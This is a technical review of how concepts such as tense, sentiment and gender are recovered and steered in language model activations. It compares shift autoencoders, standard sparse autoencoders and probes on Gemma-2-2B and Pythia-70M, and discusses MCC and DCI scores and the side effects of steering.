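Researchers have begun to judge the internal workings of language models by much the same standard as image encoders, although the true generator of ordinary text is also unknown. Each layer of a language model produces a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. The factors z are concepts such as tense and sentiment, and the observation is the activation vector h that the model computes from a text. A learned mapping r turns h into another list of numbers, called features. The composite map runs from concepts to text to activations to features.

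Researchers keep the trained language model fixed and train only r. They usually want to interpret the model and also control its output, so the effect of changing a feature matters as much as what the feature encodes.

### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering

Single activations are hard to interpret because one often responds to several unrelated things. As *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) explains, a main cause is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Sparse autoencoders address this with a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. The simplest kind computes

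r(h) = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = Dr(h) + b′,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses the matrices W and D and the vectors b and b′ to minimise the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the features. A Top-K autoencoder instead keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero. Neither objective mentions concepts, so a feature can still mix several of them.

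A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on labelled texts to predict a concept from activations or features. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs to change its output. Raising feature j by 1 adds column j of D, called a steering vector, to the activations.

### Training on differences between texts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, adapted the 2020 model of image pairs to text. (A first version appeared in 2025.) Their pairs differ in several unknown concepts. For instance, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three respects but share a shape and an object. The autoencoder receives only the difference between the two activation vectors, Δh, so whatever the texts share largely cancels out. Training minimises

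E‖Δh − q(r(Δh))‖², subject to E‖r(Δh)‖₀ ≤ β,

where r and q are a linear encoder and decoder, apart from constant terms, and ‖·‖₀ counts nonzero entries. The limit β is the average number of concepts that change in a pair.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- Activations are a linear function of the concepts, h = Az.
- The columns of A for the concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent, so there can be no more of these concepts than activations.
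- The concept changes in the data span every direction.
- For any two varying concepts, some pairs change one but not the other. The sizes of the changes also have a continuous distribution.

Without the limit on nonzero entries, the first three assumptions give only linear recovery. The encoder outputs MΔz for some invertible matrix M, and the decoder can undo any such M. A single steering vector could then change every concept.

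The limit removes this freedom. Each coordinate of MΔz is a weighted sum of concept changes. Because the changes are continuous, the terms of a sum cancel with probability zero, so a coordinate is nonzero whenever any concept in its sum changes. Since M is invertible, we can match each coordinate with a different concept in its sum, as in the repaired argument for the 2020 theorem. Each coordinate is then nonzero at least as often as its matched concept changes, and the limit prevents it from being nonzero more often. If the coordinate matched with tense also contained sentiment, it would be nonzero in pairs where only sentiment changes, and the total would exceed β. So each coordinate contains one concept, and the encoder recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

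The condition about which concepts change is the same one that was sufficient in the repaired argument. The table compares the rest of the result with the theorem published in 2020.

| | Image pairs, 2020 theorem | Text pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | The same k in every pair | May vary between pairs |
| What the learner knows | k | The average number of changes |
| Factors | Independent | May depend on one another |
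| From factors to observations | Any smooth invertible function | A linear function |
| What the learner recovers | All factors, on any smooth scale | The factors that vary, each multiplied by a constant |

Much of this depends on the linearity assumption. It's a common hypothesis about language models, and there is evidence for it, but it is far more restrictive than the 2020 assumption about images.

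### When concepts take only two values

Grammatical gender and language don't meet the requirement that changes be continuous. In the example below, a third of the pairs change only gender, a third only language and a third both. The table gives the number of nonzero entries for a correct encoder and for one that outputs (Δgender, Δlanguage − Δgender).

| What changes | Correct encoder | Mixed encoder, continuous changes | Mixed encoder, every change equal to 1 |
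|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

With continuous changes, the mixed encoder exceeds the limit of 1.33. When every change equals 1, the two changes cancel whenever both occur, so the mixed encoder also meets the limit and the theorem's conclusion fails.

One of Joshi and colleagues' data sets has these proportions. Its word pairs, such as "brother" and "sister", differ in gender, language or both. The theorem doesn't cover this data set, but the method may still work. In practice, the researchers limit the sum of absolute values instead of the count and keep the decoder's columns at length 1. If the two concepts' directions are perpendicular and equal in length, the average sum is 1.33 for the correct encoder and 1.61 for the mixed one, so this version still favours the correct encoder.

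### How well the concepts were recovered

Joshi and colleagues measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which Klindt and colleagues had also used. If π matches each concept with a different feature, then

MCC = max_π (1/d) Σ_i |corr(c_π(i), z_i)|.

An MCC of 1 means that each concept has a feature that is a linearly rescaled copy of it. The measure therefore tests the single-coordinate version of the 2020 definition, but it is stricter than the definition because nonlinear rescaling lowers the correlation.

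The table gives average scores for activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, two small open language models. The public autoencoders were trained on large collections of text.

| | Gemma: shift autoencoder | Gemma: public autoencoder | Gemma: probe | Pythia: shift autoencoder | Pythia: public autoencoder | Pythia: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
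| Two correlated language changes | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Flattery of the user | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The large advantage on correlated changes appears only for Gemma. On Pythia there is almost no advantage over the public autoencoder, although autoencoders trained from scratch on the same small data set did much worse. Probes performed best on the last three data sets, so they are generally the better choice for researchers who have labels.

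Scores also depend on the number of features. With exactly as many features as varying concepts, the MCC was 0.99 on all four sets of word pairs. With more features, it fell to between 0.70 and 0.76, yet steering became more accurate. Joshi and colleagues could not tell whether the larger representations were more entangled. These representations might instead spread each concept over a group of features, which lowers the MCC even though the group version of the definition allows it.

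Suitable pairs are harder to obtain than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They propose drawing two texts at random from a data set, but two random Wikipedia sentences may differ in more concepts than there are activations, which would violate the second assumption. Their own language experiments used pairs designed to contrast particular concepts.

To test steering, the researchers compared steering vectors with the actual activation differences for held-out pairs that differ in one concept. Vectors with a higher MCC generally pointed closer to the direction of those differences. An English-to-French vector learned from words for occupations also worked on words for household objects. Ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines on that transfer test.

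They also steered Gemma-2-2B with a gender vector and counted pronouns in the generated text. Female pronouns became dominant at a lower steering strength than with the public autoencoder. But pronoun counts miss other changes. For the prompt "The CEO of the tech startup announced", the CEO leaves in none of the three unsteered continuations printed in the paper, but she resigns, retires or steps down in nine of the twelve steered ones. The wording may explain this, since "announced her" leads naturally to "resignation". This is only one prompt, but it shows why a test of steering should measure several concepts.

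### A test with four labelled concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, built such a test for the same two language models. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and about science. The grammar produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. The researchers could correlate two concepts in training, usually science and positive sentiment, by repeating some kinds of sentence more often. They kept all concepts uncorrelated in the test set.

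Mueller and colleagues trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder, including the shift version, on sentences. Probes had the highest MCC when the correlation between concepts in the training data was 0.9 or lower, and Top-K and shift autoencoders were generally the best methods without labels. The shift autoencoder's score stayed about the same even at a correlation of 1.0, which they say its theory predicts. However, if the correlation is truly complete, no pair of sentences differs in one concept but not the other, so the theorem doesn't apply.

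To find out why the MCCs were well below 1, they used the DCI scores together with explicitness, which Eastwood and colleagues added in DCI-ES. Explicitness measures how complicated a predictor must be to recover a factor. One trains predictors of increasing capacity, such as deeper decision trees, and plots the prediction error against capacity. Let A_i be the area between this curve and the lowest error reached for factor i. Then

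E_i = 1 − A_i / [½(κ_T − κ_1)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)],

where κ_1 and κ_T are the smallest and largest capacities, ℓ_b is the error of a baseline guess and ℓ* is the lowest possible error. If the simplest predictor already does as well as any other, E_i = 1. If the error falls in a straight line from ℓ_b to ℓ*, E_i = 0. DCI-ES also adds size, the number of factors divided by the number of coordinates.

The scores help identify what kind of recovery has occurred. If the simplest predictor is linear, perfect informativeness and explicitness mean that the factors can be recovered up to an invertible linear map. If disentanglement and completeness are also perfect, and the conditions described earlier for the DCI scores hold, the factors are recovered up to order and sign once all variables have the same variance.

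All the sparse autoencoders in Mueller and colleagues' study had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low completeness. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. The researchers confirmed this spread by limiting the number of features that probes could use. Probe accuracy generally levelled off at about ten features, but with ReLU autoencoders it was still rising after that.

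This pattern fails the single-coordinate version of the 2020 definition but roughly fits the group version. If ten features all respond to tense and to nothing else, they form a valid group.

### Can the scores be trusted?

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the scores on artificial representations whose structure they knew. When they stored each factor in several coordinates, such as a sine and a cosine, the MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor to 0.65 with ten, while DCI disentanglement stayed near 1. We would therefore expect a representation that fits the group version to have a low MCC and high DCI disentanglement.

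In the same experiments, the DCI disentanglement of representations that mixed the factors linearly rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to 0.80 with ten. Sparse autoencoders have far more features than the four concepts in Mueller and colleagues' study, so the number of features could partly inflate their high disentanglement scores.

Another weakness of the MCC is that correlation between the factors can raise the score of a representation that mixes them. For the representation (2s + h, s + 2h), where s and h have equal variance, the MCC is 0.89 if the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on uncorrelated concepts.

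The MCC's other weakness is that features can match factors by chance. With m random coordinates and n samples, the best match for a factor has a correlation of roughly √(2 log m / n), or about 0.3 for 1,000 coordinates and 150 samples. *Who Guards the Guardians?* calls the MCC unreliable once m reaches about a tenth of n. The word-pair experiments with shift autoencoders used only 100 to 200 samples and usually as many features as activations, so their scores should be compared with those of random features, though chance matches alone would not explain scores near 0.9. Mueller and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the matching features on the training set and computing the correlations on the test set.

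### Steering one concept at a time

Mueller and colleagues then selected the feature most correlated with each value of each concept, such as past tense, and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the model's final layer measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. Let T_ij be the change in value j when the researchers steer the feature for value i. They defined

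selectivity_i = |T_ii| / Σ_j |T_ij| and independence_i = |T_ii| / Σ_j |T_ji|,

where j runs over the values of the other concepts. Selectivity is low if a feature has large side effects, and independence is low if other concepts' features affect the target. Both can exceed 1. The table gives the averages, with the highest score for any single value in brackets, at a training correlation of 0.1.

| | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
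|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Top-K | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Shift autoencoder | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |

A feature with a selectivity of 0.29 has side effects totaling 3.4 times its intended effect. The total is high because it covers seven to nine other values and counts a shift from present to past twice, once for each tense, but each side effect would still average about 40% to 50% of the intended effect. Raising the training correlation to 0.9 did not consistently worsen the scores. For example, Top-K selectivity on Gemma rose to 0.67.

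Steering a feature to five times its highest natural value is a strong intervention, and gentler steering might have fewer side effects. The choice of features might also matter, because Arad and co-authors had found that the features that detect a concept in the input mostly do not control it in the output. When Mueller and colleagues instead chose the features with the greatest estimated influence on the final probes, the effects grew but became slightly less selective.

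The researchers also tested whether features interact by steering two at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 in every case. This is unsurprising for the shift autoencoders, because they act on the final layer, where the probes also measure the effects, and a linear decoder followed by a linear probe always gives additive effects. The other autoencoders act on a middle layer, so their results do provide information about the language model.

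### How separate features can have mixed effects

A small example reproduces all these findings. Suppose the activations are (t, s), where t is tense and s is sentiment, and an encoder outputs three features, (t, t, s). Each feature depends on one concept, and the first two form a group for tense, so the encoder satisfies the group version of the definition. Let the decoder multiply the three features by the vectors (1, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 1) and add the results:

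t(1, 1) + t(0, −1) + s(0, 1) = (t, s).

The reconstruction is perfect, and the effects of different features are exactly additive. But raising only the first feature by 1 adds (1, 1) to the activations, which changes sentiment as much as tense. Raising both tense features together adds (1, 0), which changes only tense.

The definition concerns how features change when concepts change. Steering instead changes features in order to change concepts, and changing one feature in a group produces a combination that no text would produce. The features therefore pass the encoder-based test described by Shu et al. but fail the generator-based one. This could not happen with one feature per concept and perfect linear reconstruction, because each decoder column would have to be the direction of a single concept.

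The example does not establish why steering disturbed other concepts in the trained models. Sparsity penalties discourage features that cancel each other, and the later layers of a language model may link concepts that were separate in the middle layers. The example does suggest testing the effect of steering a concept's whole group of features in the proportions found in real text.

### Further evidence from 2026

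Whether a concept needs a group of features depends partly on the autoencoder. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined 15 concepts, which were image classes and the star ratings of reviews. With ReLU autoencoders, several features together best captured 13 of them. When the comparison included Top-K autoencoders, a single Top-K feature gave the best result for 12 of the 15.

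Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied effects on the output more directly by removing one feature at a time from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recording how the model's scores for possible next words changed. A feature that reliably controlled the output would change the scores in the same direction each time, but such features were rare in all three kinds of autoencoder they tested. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions. Features involved in copying or applying a rule from the prompt mostly had scattered effects, which makes sense because the correct output depends on the prompt.

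The same study found an extreme case of spreading in a search for the smallest set of features needed to change a city's country. The search selected 12,900 of about 65,000 features in the ReLU autoencoder and 2,828 in the Top-K one. A group that large could satisfy the 2020 definition if its features responded to nothing else, but nobody could read or adjust it by hand.

Hoang and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and co-authors, in which autoencoders with frozen random encoders and decoders did about as well as fully trained ones at sparse probing and causal editing. Success on those two tests is therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's concepts.
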